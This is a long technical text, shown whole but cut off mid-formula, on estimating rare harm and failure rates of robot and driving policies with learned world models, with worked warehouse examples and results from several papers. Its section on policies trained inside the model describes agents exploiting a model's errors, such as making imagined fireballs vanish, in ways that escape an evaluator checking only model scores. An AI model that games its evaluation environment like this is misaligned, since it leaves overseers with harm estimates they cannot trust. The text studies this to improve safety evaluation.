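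The advantage is larger in long runs. In *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, Duan and Wang (2020) prove that, for linear models, fitting the environment and fitting the future value directly give identical estimates, which can also be written as a weighted sum over the log. With enough data, the error grows linearly with the number of steps in a run, whereas with products of weights it grows exponentially. Their proof assumes the linear model is rich enough to represent the true dynamics.

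If the old robot never swerved near a person, the table's entry for that action is 0/0, so the evaluator can see that the data is missing. A neural network would still return a number. It might generalise from the 1,980 swerves in empty aisles, none of which hurt anyone, and predict an injury rate of zero. Or it might generalise from a trial in which the robot hit a dummy in 3 of 10 swerves, and predict 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0015 for the new policy. Both predictions fit the log equally well, so the difference comes entirely from how the network generalises.

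van Hasselt and colleagues make the same point about learning. A model that matched every stored transition perfectly, and started only from stored situations, would generate the same experience as replaying the log. They therefore expected replay to do at least as well as an imperfect model used in this way, and tested the idea on 26 Atari video games. Their replay-based agent matched a published model-based agent after 70,000 interactions with the games, and scored about 25% higher after 100,000. These results concern learning to play, not estimating harm, but they support looking for a model's benefit in situations and actions that the log lacks.

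Such generalisation can be well founded. A model that has learned how far a loaded robot slides on a wet floor may correctly predict the slide at a speed the old policy never used. But that prediction relies on the new case being similar enough to the recorded ones, and someone has to judge whether it is.

### A model that leaves out the person

A model can also mispredict the outcomes of actions that the log contains. Suppose the warehouse model's compressed representation of the scene omits whether a person is present. The log has about 2,000 swerves and 4 injuries, so the model learns an injury rate of 4/2,000 = 0.002 per swerve. The table shows the model's predictions for the old policy, the new policy and an alternative policy that swerves in 50% of empty runs but in only 2% of encounters with a person.

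| Policy | Swerves over all runs | Predicted injury rate | True injury rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2% | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| New | 2.48% | 0.00005 | 0.001 |
| Alternative | 49.52% | 0.00099 | 0.00004 |

The model reproduces the old policy's injury rate exactly, so an evaluator who checks it against the log will find nothing wrong. Yet it predicts a rate 20 times too low for the new policy and 25 times too high for the alternative, which would lead the evaluator to choose the more dangerous of the two. A longer log wouldn't help, because the ratio of injuries to swerves would stay at 0.002.

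Training does little to prevent this, because the person matters in so few transitions. Over the whole log of 100,000 runs, the squared error of the injury predictions totals about 4.0 for the pooled model and 3.2 for one that takes the person into account. If the model also has to predict camera images, rendering the floor slightly better could easily improve its training score by more than this 0.8 difference.

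Even a model that can represent the rare case may default to the common one. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated collisions in which the objects' bounciness or relative mass could differ without any visible sign. Each model received a short video showing how the objects behaved, then had to predict a collision from a different starting position. In the published example, a strong existing method saw a rare kind of behaviour, but its prediction after the collision stayed closer to the common kind. A single example doesn't establish how often this happens.

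Their own method makes the preference for common behaviour explicit. It chooses a rare explanation over a common one only if the rare one fits the video better by more than

$$\tau \log\frac{n_{\text{common}}}{n_{\text{rare}}}$$

where the $n$'s count training examples and the evaluator sets $\tau$. In the two-dimensional scenes, the method's average position error was 0.090 metres, compared with 0.177 for the best existing method. Setting $\tau$ to zero removes the preference altogether, but that is not automatically right for estimating a rate. When the evidence is ambiguous, the common explanation really is likelier, and ignoring this would overstate rare conditions.

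Random checks of a model often miss such faults. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) applies the arithmetic of zero counts to models written as code. A rule that rarely matters may be missing from every sample. No learner can then infer the rule from those samples, and a test of the same size can pass a model that lacks it. In the warehouse, a check on 1,000 fresh runs would probably contain no swerve near a person.

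### One-step errors and the states the policy visits

The pooled model is right for one policy and badly wrong for another because its one-step errors matter only at the states and actions a policy visits. The *simulation identity* is an exact formula for this effect.

Write $\hat H_t(s)$ for the model's predicted probability that a run now in situation $s$ at step $t$ will end in harm, with $\hat H = 1$ once harm has occurred. Now consider a run whose first $k$ steps take place in the real environment and whose remaining steps take place in the model. With $k = 0$ the harm rate of such runs is the model's estimate, and with $k$ equal to the full length $n$ it is the true rate. Increasing $k$ by one replaces a single imagined step with a real one. The resulting change is the model's error at that step, averaged over the situations the policy reaches in the real environment. Adding up all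 $n$ changes gives

$$p - \hat p = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} E_{\pi,\,\text{real}}\Big[\, E_{s' \sim T}\,\hat H_{t+1}(s') \;-\; E_{s' \sim \hat T}\,\hat H_{t+1}(s') \Big]$$

where the outer average is over the real situations and actions at step $t$, and the inner ones are over what follows in reality and in the model. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, prove the equivalent statement for rewards that count less the later they arrive. They also use it to study when a model's errors for two policies cancel, so that it ranks them correctly despite misjudging both.

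The formula accounts for the warehouse results exactly. The model's injury probability is 0.198 too low when the robot swerves near a person and 0.002 too high when it swerves in an empty aisle.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Swerves near a person: share × error | 0.0002 × 0.198 = 0.0000396 | 0.005 × 0.198 = 0.00099 |
| Swerves in an empty aisle: share × error | 0.0198 × (−0.002) = −0.0000396 | 0.0198 × (−0.002) = −0.0000396 |
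| True rate minus predicted rate | 0 | 0.00095 |

The two errors cancel under the old policy, but the new policy makes one of them 25 times as common and leaves the other unchanged, so they no longer cancel. The model's average one-step error on held-out log data can't reveal this, because that average uses the old policy's mix of situations.

The bracket in the formula also shows why general prediction quality is a poor guide to the accuracy of a harm estimate. A model can produce near-perfect images and still misjudge the one contact that causes an injury. Getting the colour of every shelf wrong, however, adds no error to the estimate if colour doesn't affect the predicted harm.

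### Why a small error can still be too large

If the evaluator can't average the errors over the right situations, an alternative is to require a small error everywhere. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next situation, for any situation and action. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much of the real and imagined distributions still overlaps after each step. At least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the overlap survives every step, so at least $(1-\delta)^n$ is left after $n$ steps. The two harm rates can differ only through the part that no longer overlaps:

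$$|p - \hat p| \;\le\; 1 - (1-\delta)^n \;\approx\; n\delta$$

With a one-step error of 0.0001, the predicted harm rate over 100 steps can be wrong by about 0.01, ten times the new warehouse policy's true rate. If the model predicts 0.001, the bound guarantees only that the true rate is between 0 and 0.011. The older version of this bound adds up the one-step errors, so it can exceed 100% in long runs. Lobel and Parr's version fixes that, but for rare harm it gives almost the same result (here, 0.00995 instead of 0.01).

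Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to prove that their bound is the best possible. In a similar example, every real step carries a 0.0001 chance of injury that the model omits. The model is correct 99.99% of the time at each step, but it predicts a harm rate of zero when the true rate over 100 steps is 0.00995. A real model's errors rarely all point the same way, so the bound usually overstates the error, but an evaluator can't tell by how much without other evidence.

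The one-step error would have to be at most 0.000005 to guarantee an estimate within 50% of a true rate of 0.001. By the rule of three, ruling out an omitted outcome of that probability takes about 600,000 observations of the same action in the same situation, but the warehouse log has only 20 swerves near a person.

The average error is also easy to confuse with the largest error, which is the one the bound requires. The pooled model's absolute error in injury probability averages only 0.00008 over the log, below the 0.0001 that seemed excellent, but its largest error is 0.198.

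### Averaged outcomes and low-randomness sampling

Some models miss dangers because of the form of their predictions. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that training on squared error can favour an average of outcomes that could never occur together. Suppose a person at the edge of an aisle stays still 80% of the time and otherwise steps 2 metres out. The prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.4 metres. If the robot's path begins 1 metre out, the model predicts a safe pass every time, even though the person steps into the path 20% of the time.

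Averaging possible outcomes can also make a model predict harm that wouldn't happen. If a person ahead of a robot always jumps clear, half the time to the left and half to the right, their average position is in the robot's path. Van Hasselt and colleagues add that the average of several possible situations may itself be impossible, so the model's next prediction, which starts from it, may be meaningless.

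A model that predicts several outcomes with a probability for each avoids this, provided the evaluator samples them in the right proportions. Many generative models have a *temperature* setting, which controls how random the samples are. A common version replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At temperature $\tau = 1$, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely outcome, which often makes each sample look cleaner. If a perfect warehouse model gives an injury a probability of 0.2 after a swerve near a person, sampling at $\tau = 0.5$ lowers this to 0.059, and the new policy's estimated injury rate falls from 0.001 to 0.0003. At $\tau = 0.1$, the estimate is about 5 in a billion. Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect.

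Video generators that follow written prompts can't be used to estimate how often an event happens either. A user who asks for a pedestrian stepping in front of the car sets how often that happens, just as an evaluator does by placing a person in front of the warehouse robot on every run.

### Drift towards familiar situations

Imagined situations usually become less realistic as a rollout goes on. To detect this, evaluators often train several models on the same data and measure how much they disagree. The models tend to differ where the data is thin, so strong disagreement suggests that the rollout has reached situations the data barely covers.

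Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found that this warning can fail in *latent* models, which compress camera images into a short list of numbers and predict how those numbers change. They studied the type used in Dreamer, a widely used method for training agents on imagined experience. After training the models on four simulated movement tasks, such as running and hopping, they started 50-step imagined runs from familiar and unfamiliar situations and compared them with the same actions carried out in the original simulator.

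When a run started in an unfamiliar situation, the models disagreed strongly at first, but their disagreement soon fell to its normal level even as the predicted body position kept moving away from the true one. The imagined runs seemed to return to situations common in the training data, where the models agree. But a model that worked directly with joint positions and speeds became unstable in unfamiliar situations, and its disagreement stayed high, so the failure was visible.

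Berger and colleagues also compared predicted and actual rewards from 1,000 random starting points per trained model, and the drifting rollouts consistently overestimated reward. One-step predictions from real observations were accurate. In a harm estimate, the equivalent error would be a simulated robot that stumbles and then resumes walking normally without any physical cause. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) similarly reports that driving models often predict a harmless outcome when a collision is imminent.

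The evidence for the pull comes from two-dimensional plots of the models' internal states, and Berger and colleagues describe the pull as an observation rather than a definitive finding. The optimism may also depend on the training data, because the familiar situations in these tasks were mostly ones in which the agent was doing well. If the log came from a reckless policy, collisions could be familiar, and the same pull might then exaggerate harm.

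### Policies trained inside the model

The discussion so far assumes that the candidate policy is unrelated to the model's errors. This assumption fails when developers train the policy inside the same model, because training rewards any behaviour that scores highly there, including behaviour that succeeds only because the model is wrong.

The classic example is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play in a version of the video game Doom where the player must dodge fireballs, and trained a neural network to imitate the game. They then trained a small agent entirely inside the imitation to survive as long as possible. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, but these tricks don't work in the real game.

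Ha and Schmidhuber repeated the training at several temperatures. The scores are average survival times in steps, and a game lasts at most 2,100.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent almost always survived to the end in the model, but in the real game it did slightly worse than random play, which scored 210. It survived 11 times as long in the model as in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, its survival time was 16% shorter in the model than in the real game, because the extra randomness made the model harder.

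The table doesn't isolate the effect of training. At a temperature of 0.1 the imagined monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so any policy would have looked safe. Raising the temperature added randomness, which restored the fireballs and made the model's faults harder for the agent to exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber needed scores from the real game to find that a temperature of 1.15 worked best. An evaluator without real runs would have only the model's own scores, which were highest at the worst setting.

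Researchers now call this problem *model exploitation*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that performs better in the real environment. The pooled warehouse model meets this definition, since it ranks the new policy above the safer alternative. The paper proves that, in environments with finitely many situations and actions, such reversals are essentially unavoidable once the set of possible policies is rich enough. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent them. The theorem doesn't show that reversals are common or that the differences between the policies are large.

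For large reversals the paper gives a limit. Suppose harm of up to 1 can occur at every step, $\delta$ is the model's largest one-step error as before, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest reversal the evaluator will tolerate. No pair of policies is reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ in both the model and reality if the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which later harm still counts, is at most

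$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With a one-step error of 0.0001 and a tolerance of 0.001, this gives about 3.7 steps. As with Lobel and Parr's bound, longer rollouts may be fine in practice, but the guarantee does not cover them.

Exploiting a model's errors doesn't always raise a policy's score in the model. Ariq and Ahmad took ten trained policies for each of two simulated movement tasks and trained them further against a fixed model. One policy's real score fell from 328.8 to 150.0, while its score in the model rose only from 371.6 to 372.9. On average, real scores fell by 22.4 in the running task and 28.5 in the walking task, while scores in the model fell by 4.6 and 17.5, about a fifth and three fifths as much. An evaluator who watched only for suspiciously good scores would have missed most of these failures.

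Choosing among finished policies has a similar effect, even without training inside the model. Suppose the model fails to predict the harm from 1 policy in 100. A policy picked at random has a 1% chance of being one of these. If a developer compares 100 policies and keeps the one with the lowest predicted harm, there is a 63% chance that the comparison includes at least one such policy, and with 1,000 policies the chance is nearly 100%. The developer is then likely to choose a misjudged policy, because its predicted harm rate is too low. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes the same effect in planning, where searching for high predicted scores leads to regions that random checks of the model never covered.

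For Wang and colleagues, the value of a model-based evaluation therefore depends on how independent the model is of the system under test. An evaluator can train a separate model for testing, which prevents the candidate from exploiting that model's errors. But a second model trained on the same log may have the same gaps as the first. If both leave out the person in the warehouse, both predict an injury rate of 0.00005, and their agreement is not evidence that the rate is correct.

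## Do learned models hide failures or invent them?

Errors in a learned environment model can make a harm estimate too low or too high. Since 2025, several research groups have measured which happens, mostly with robot arms and *video world models*, which take a camera image and a robot's commands and generate video of what should happen next.

A model can miss a failure, by predicting success for a run that really fails, or raise a false alarm, by predicting failure for a run that really succeeds. Suppose a policy fails in a share $p$ of real runs. If the model misses a share $m$ of those failures and raises false alarms in a share $f$ of the successes, the predicted failure rate is

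$$\hat p = (1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Missed failures and false alarms offset each other in the estimated failure rate, as hidden and false crashes do in traffic replay. When half of all runs fail, equal rates of the two errors cancel out. When one run in 1,000 fails, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% roughly offsets missing every failure. A model with fixed error rates can therefore underestimate the failure rate of a policy that fails often and overestimate that of a policy that rarely fails.

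### Predicted and actual success rates

In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) trained a video model on recordings from several robots and from LIBERO, a hand-built simulator of tabletop tasks. The recordings included runs by OpenVLA, a policy that controls a robot arm. They then ran OpenVLA inside the model, had GPT-4o judge from sampled frames whether each attempt succeeded, and compared the success rates with those in LIBERO. To test less familiar behaviour, they added random noise to OpenVLA's actions.

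| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, Long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| OpenVLA with noise 0.1, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| OpenVLA with noise 0.2, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| OpenVLA with noise 0.5, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

The model underestimated the familiar policy's performance and greatly overestimated that of the noisy versions. GPT-4o's mistakes explain little of the underestimate, since it missed only about 5% of successes in videos from LIBERO.

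Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the world model preserves rankings, because the order is correct within the first four rows and within the last three. But the first four rows rank tasks for a single policy, OpenVLA. Averaged over those four groups of tasks, OpenVLA succeeds in 66.5% of runs in LIBERO and 42% in the world model. The version with the least added noise succeeds in 50% of runs in the world model, so it appears slightly better there than the original. This difference is within sampling error, but an evaluator using the world model would still have no sign that the noise had ruined the policy.

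Later studies have tested more models against real robots. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ran three policies on 17 tasks inside five world models, using WorldGym, the later version of Quevedo's test, and compared the results with a real robot's success rates. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) used more than 324,000 runs to study what makes seven world models agree with real execution, and the paper's own model beat strong competitors by 14.9% on its main measure of agreement. These results are encouraging for developers choosing between policies.

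Such studies provide less evidence about harm rates because they usually report correlations, which can be perfect even when every estimate is ten times too low. Pooling policies and tasks can also produce a high correlation simply because some tasks are harder for every policy.

The judge can also hide failures. In the WorldGym test, a language model judges a 40-frame run from its first, middle and last frames. Those frames are enough to show whether a carrot ended up on a plate, but they would not show a brief collision with someone's hand that happened between them.

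### The wrong failures behind a plausible total

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared how policies fail in seven world models with how they fail in two simulators and on a real humanoid robot. Each run in a world model started from the same image, robot position and instruction as a reference run in a simulator or on the robot. The same policy chose its actions based on the model's output. In the simulators, the team also repeated the reference runs from the same starting scenes to measure how much two sets of results differ by chance.

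Their main results come from RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots, where five policies attempted 20 tasks 50 times each. Experts labelled each failure as a planning failure, such as reaching for the wrong object, or an execution failure, such as dropping the right one. The best world model's frequencies for these two types were off by 15.9 percentage points on average, and the worst model's by 33.5. Repeating the reference runs gave a difference of 6.1 points. Extra time turned only 17 of 3,500 failed imagined runs into successes, so early cut-offs don't explain the models' failures.

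The models were worse at predicting the stage at which a policy fails. When the policy FastWAM had to arrange blocks by size, 66% of its runs in the simulator failed while it was grasping the smallest block and 16% while it was placing a block. In the world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. The overall failure rates were closer, at 88% in the simulator and 76% in DreamDojo, so an evaluator who compared only those would have thought DreamDojo fairly accurate.

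The stage at which a robot fails can matter more for harm than how often it fails overall. A robot that fails to pick up a knife hurts nobody, but one that drops the knife while carrying it might hurt someone.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues also tested whether the models preserve differences between policies. For each task, they correlated the five policies' results in the model with their results in the simulator, then averaged the correlations over tasks.

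| Source of predictions | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failures at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated simulator runs | 0.942 | 0.903 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim | 0.260 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 |

Even the success rates agree poorly for most models. Three of the five policies are versions of one policy trained on different amounts of data, which makes them harder to tell apart, but they were easy to distinguish in repeated simulator runs. Agreement on the stage of failure is close to zero for every model, including the one with the best agreement on success rates.

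On the real humanoid, which swept up trash and collected clothes, the errors in failure type were smaller for some models, ranging from 9 to 24 points. The team didn't repeat those reference runs, so part of that error could be due to chance.

### When a small change in the scene makes a policy fail

A policy that works reliably may fail when an object is slightly further away or turned slightly more. To find such boundaries, Zhang, Tang and colleagues changed an object's position, orientation or size in steps. They kept 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions in RoboTwin whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points over ten runs each. They then measured the reference rates again so that chance results in the first runs couldn't inflate the differences. In each world model, they ran each policy ten times per condition.

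In one pair, a policy called LingBot-VLA-v2 had to adjust a bottle. Its success rate fell from 100% to 0% when the bottle's starting angle changed from −60° to −80°. Four of the seven models predicted that success would rise, and one predicted no change. The other two predicted a fall of 20 percentage points, which is two runs out of ten and could be due to chance.

Suppose bottles stand at −80° in 5% of real runs, where the policy always fails, and at −60° in the rest, where it always succeeds. The true failure rate is 5%, but a model that is right about −60° and predicts a success rate only 20 points lower at −80° gives a failure rate of 1%. An evaluator using one of the four models that predicted a higher success rate at −80° would think that angle was safer and might not test it on a real robot.

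Across all pairs and models, 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%) understated the change in success. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the seven models share the same 60 pairs, so the comparisons aren't independent, and the team chose the pairs because the changes were large. No model can overstate a fall from 100% to 0%, so even random errors would look like understatement. Many of the real changes were probably that extreme. Repeated measurements agreed to within 2 points on average, which is unlikely with ten runs unless a policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

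The direction of the change is a fairer test. The best model for each kind of change got the direction right in 69% of cases for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size, compared with at least 95% for repeated simulator runs.

In LIBERO, the same team found models that missed such boundaries because they predicted failure everywhere. Turning a book from 40° to 50° lowered one policy's actual success rate from 100% to 70%, but three models predicted 0% success at both angles. When the task was to put soup and sauce in a basket, DreamDojo predicted that 98–100% of runs would fail at the first grasp, depending on the policy, but 18–36% actually did.

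### The same actions in the model and the simulator

Once a policy reacts to generated video, its actions soon differ from those in the reference run, which makes it hard to tell what caused a wrong prediction. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, avoided this by testing fixed sequences of actions. They altered successful LIBERO demonstrations in six ways, for example by weakening the grip or releasing an object too early, then ran the altered actions in the simulator to see what really happened. On the Goal tasks, 484 altered runs failed and 1,196 still succeeded.

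They gave the same actions to Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future images and a score for how well the task will turn out, and counted a score above 0.5 as a prediction of success. After further training on its original data, the model predicted success for 80% of the failed runs and 69% of the successful ones, so it told them apart no better than chance.

A standard measure of this ability is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and this model scored 0.495.

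Xu and colleagues then trained the released model on its original data plus 242 failed and 580 successful altered runs, a method they call CureWM. Four separately trained versions predicted success for 30%, 38%, 41% and 43% of the failed test runs. The table compares the first version with the model trained only on the original data. The failure rates in the last two columns were calculated from the published error rates and the number of runs in each test set.

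| LIBERO tasks | Failures predicted as successes | False alarms | AUROC | Actual failure rate | Predicted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80% → 30% | 31% → 38% | 0.50 → 0.74 | 29% | 28% → 47% |
| Spatial | 64% → 48% | 36% → 35% | 0.52 → 0.63 | 45% | 36% → 43% |
| Object | 54% → 37% | 57% → 59% | 0.47 → 0.59 | 35% | 53% → 61% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99% → 99% | 0.48 → 0.49 | 52% | 98% → 98% |

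On the Goal tasks, the unrepaired model predicted the failure rate almost exactly, but only because its missed failures and false alarms happened to cancel out. It could not predict which runs would fail. The repaired model is much better at recognising failures, but its predicted rate is 18 points too high, so an evaluator who checked only the overall rate would have kept the unrepaired model.

If a policy failed once in 1,000 runs, these error rates would give predicted failure rates of 31% before the repair and 38% after it. Xu and colleagues don't treat the score as a probability, and an evaluator could reduce false alarms by choosing a stricter cut-off. But at this AUROC, any cut-off strict enough to estimate a one-in-1,000 failure rate would probably also miss nearly all the real failures.

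### Lower optimism or plain pessimism

A model that always predicts failure never wrongly predicts success. The model tested on LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, came close to this. It predicted success for only 2.5% of the failures, but it predicted failure for 99% of the successes.

The cut-off may be part of the problem. Training reduces the target score by 1% for each step remaining before success, so if a step is a single action, even a certain success 69 steps away has a target just below 0.5. But a lower cut-off wouldn't make the model separate successes from failures, because an AUROC of 0.48 means that failures outscored successes slightly more often than not.

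Xu and colleagues also deliberately made a model pessimistic by labelling all 822 altered training runs as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. This model predicted success for 10% of the failures in the training data, compared with 17% for the model trained with correct labels. But its average score for successful actions also dropped, to 0.147. On new runs, the average gap between its scores for successes and failures was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for the model trained with correct labels.

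The properly trained model learned more than which kinds of alteration are dangerous: its average AUROC was still 0.714, up from 0.537, when the team compared only runs with the same kind and strength of alteration. But false alarms rose from 35% to 68% in runs where the robot tilted its wrist. When the team left wrist tilts out of the altered training runs, the models became worse at recognising one of the two groups of wrist-tilt failures, so an evaluator can't assume that training on known failures will help a model recognise a new kind.

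Most of the test failures also came from demonstrations that the models had already seen in their original, successful form. Only 53 of the 484 failures came from unseen demonstrations, and for those the unrepaired model predicted success in just 28% of cases and the repaired model in 11%. These 53 failures came from only three demonstrations, so they don't show that familiarity caused the 80% figure, but they are a reason not to expect the same figure elsewhere.

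In a test on a real robot arm that moved a cup, the repair reduced optimistic predictions from 27 of 30 failures to 10 of 30. Xu and colleagues used a different model for this test, and counted a prediction as optimistic if its final image was closer to a recorded success than to a recorded failure. This measure seems to overcount optimistic predictions. In the first half of the test, it classed 13 of the unrepaired model's 15 predictions as successes, while people who watched the videos classed only 8 that way. The people saw no successes among the repaired model's 15 predictions, so their judgments also showed a reduction.

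### What a model can learn from successes

Robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and usually show only one action in each situation. Xu and colleagues prove that a model can then fit the data perfectly well without considering the action. If every situation $x$ comes with a single action $\pi(x)$, any predictor $g(x,a)$ can be replaced by

$$h(x) = g\big(x, \pi(x)\big)$$

which depends only on the situation and makes the same prediction for every recorded run.

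Ignoring the action raises a predictor's loss only if the data contains the same situation with both a successful action and a failing one. A predictor that ignores the action must give both runs the same probability of success, $q$. Its loss on the pair under the usual logarithmic score is $-\ln q - \ln(1-q)$, which is at least $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$. A predictor that uses the action can get the loss close to zero. The proof shows only that a predictor can ignore the action, and a real network may still learn the action's effect from similar situations in which the robot acted differently.

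An experiment gives the argument some support. It compared a model trained on 140 failures from altered demonstrations with one trained on 140 failures from a policy's own runs, with otherwise identical training. The gap in scores between successes and failures was 0.124 for the first model and 0.014 for the second. But the test runs were also altered demonstrations, which favours the first model.

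*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that training on more successes can make a model worse at showing failures. It tested 12 world model configurations on actions or instructions that should lead to failure, and scored how often the video showed the failure. The smaller version of DreamDojo scored 48.7%. After further training on successful runs of a humanoid robot, its completion rate on ordinary tasks rose from 14% to 92%, but its score on failures fell to 23.1%. The larger version scored lower, at 12.8% both before and after the same training.

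These scores are rough. Eleven of the 12 are multiples of 1/39, which suggests that each model had about 39 test cases and that the smaller DreamDojo fell from 19 cases to 9. Yang and colleagues also relied on basic physics to decide that the altered actions would fail. When Xu and colleagues carried out the same six kinds of alteration in LIBERO, only 47% of runs failed at the strongest setting. The robots, tasks and settings were different, but if some of MiraBench's altered actions would have succeeded, its scores exaggerate the models' optimism.

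A high score can also reflect pessimism. The best model on failures, Wan 2.1, scored 87.2%, but it completed only 58% of ordinary tasks.

Training on successes doesn't always stop a model from generating failures. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a world model called Prophet. They first trained it on a large mixture of robot recordings, then adapted it to the BRIDGE dataset using only successful demonstrations. Prophet still generated runs in which the gripper stopped short of an object or drifted away after touching it.

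One likely reason is that every successful recording shows the gripper near the object before the grasp, while the object stays where it is. A model can learn from this what happens when the gripper never reaches the object. It has much less chance to learn how a cup slips or breaks. The earlier, broader training may also have included failed attempts.

The evidence that Prophet generates failures consists of selected examples, which don't show whether it generates them at the right rate. Policies trained in versions of Prophet that had been adapted to a real robot arm succeeded 25 to 30 percentage points more often on that arm. This is indirect evidence that Prophet's generated runs are useful, but a model can be good enough for training and still give the wrong failure rate.

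Prophet also learned a behavior that could hide failures. The people who recorded the real-robot demonstrations sometimes adjusted an object partway through a run, and Prophet sometimes moves objects in the same way. Zhang, Huang and colleagues present this as a sign of how closely the model follows its data, but it is a problem for evaluation because a simulated object may move into the robot's reach when no one would be there to move it in a real run.

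### Why traffic models can crash too often

Learned traffic models can instead invent crashes. NeuralNDE, a traffic simulator from 2023, used a neural network to imitate recorded drivers, and without correction its cars crashed far more often than real ones. As in replay, false crashes can easily outnumber the rare real ones, and small errors in position are enough to cause them. Suppose cars pass within a metre of each other 10,000 times for every real crash. A model that wrongly turns 1% of these passes into crashes will produce 100 false crashes for each real one.

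Random errors can create harm or remove it, depending on what counts as harm. In traffic, a crash occurs when two outlines overlap, which random movement tends to cause. A robot's task succeeds only if many steps go right, so random errors tend to turn successes into failures. Quevedo and colleagues saw objects vanish or change into other objects in their generated videos. If a model has a 1% chance of ruining the scene at each step, a run that should succeed after 100 steps does so only 37% of the time. This fits their results, in which the Long tasks lost the largest share of their successes.

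However, a rendering error that creates a false task failure can also hide an injury. If a vase vanishes from the robot's hand during a rollout, the task fails, but the vase can't fall on anyone's foot. The robot studies in this section measure task failure, so a model that overestimates failure in their tests may still underestimate harm.

Training data also adds bias. If a model largely ignores the robot's actions, it will tend to predict whatever usually followed similar scenes in its training data, which in most robot datasets is success. Driving models can also learn to avoid crashes unrealistically well. In ReactSim-Bench, some simulated cars with low collision counts accelerated or steered in ways that real cars rarely do.

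### Calibrating to a known rate

NeuralNDE's developers corrected its crash rate by adding two components. One detects when simulated cars are about to collide, and the other replaces the dangerous movement with a safe one. The simulator still lets a small share of these collisions happen, and the developers set that share so that the frequency and types of crashes match real crash statistics.

The simplest form of calibration multiplies every prediction by the same factor. If the old policy's true rate is $p_{\text{old}}$ and the model predicts $\hat p_{\text{old}}$, the corrected estimate for a new policy is

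$$\hat p_{\text{new}} \times \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{\hat p_{\text{old}}}$$

This is correct only if the model is wrong by the same factor for both policies.

Suppose human drivers have 50 rear-end and 50 side collisions over some distance, while an uncorrected model predicts 9,900 and 100. Multiplying the model's total by 0.01 gives the correct figure of 100. A new driving system then halves the rear-end collisions and quadruples the side collisions, for a true total of 225. The model predicts 4,950 and 400, or 53.5 in total after the same correction. The corrected estimate therefore shows crashes falling by nearly half when they have actually more than doubled.

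Matching each type of crash separately, as NeuralNDE does, solves this problem. With one factor for rear-end collisions and another for side collisions, the estimate is 25 + 200 = 225. But the same problem can occur within a single type of crash. The warehouse model that left out the person needed no correction for the old policy, yet its estimate for the new policy was still 20 times too low.

Calibration can make an estimate less accurate, as figures from Quevedo and colleagues show. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the original OpenVLA failed in 33.5% of runs in LIBERO and 58% in the world model, which gives a correction factor of 0.58. The version with the least noise failed in 50% of runs in the world model, so its corrected estimate is 29%. Its actual failure rate was 91%, so the uncorrected estimate was closer.

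## Searching for rare failures and turning finds into rates

Calibration corrects an estimated rate, and calculating that rate requires examples of harm. When harm occurs once in a million runs, even a fast hand-built simulator produces very few harmful runs.

### Plain random runs in a simulator

The simplest test is to draw starting scenes at random, run the candidate policy in each and count the harms. At a true rate of one in a million, an evaluator needs 3 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm, and about 100 million to estimate the rate with a typical error of 10%. If a run takes one second, 100 million runs take one computer just over three years, or 1,000 computers 28 hours. That may be acceptable for simple traffic simulations, but a run with rendered camera images or hundreds of tool calls can take minutes.

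More computers don't reduce the simulator's own bias. Its harm rate is

$$\hat p = \sum_c \hat P(c)\,\hat h(c)$$

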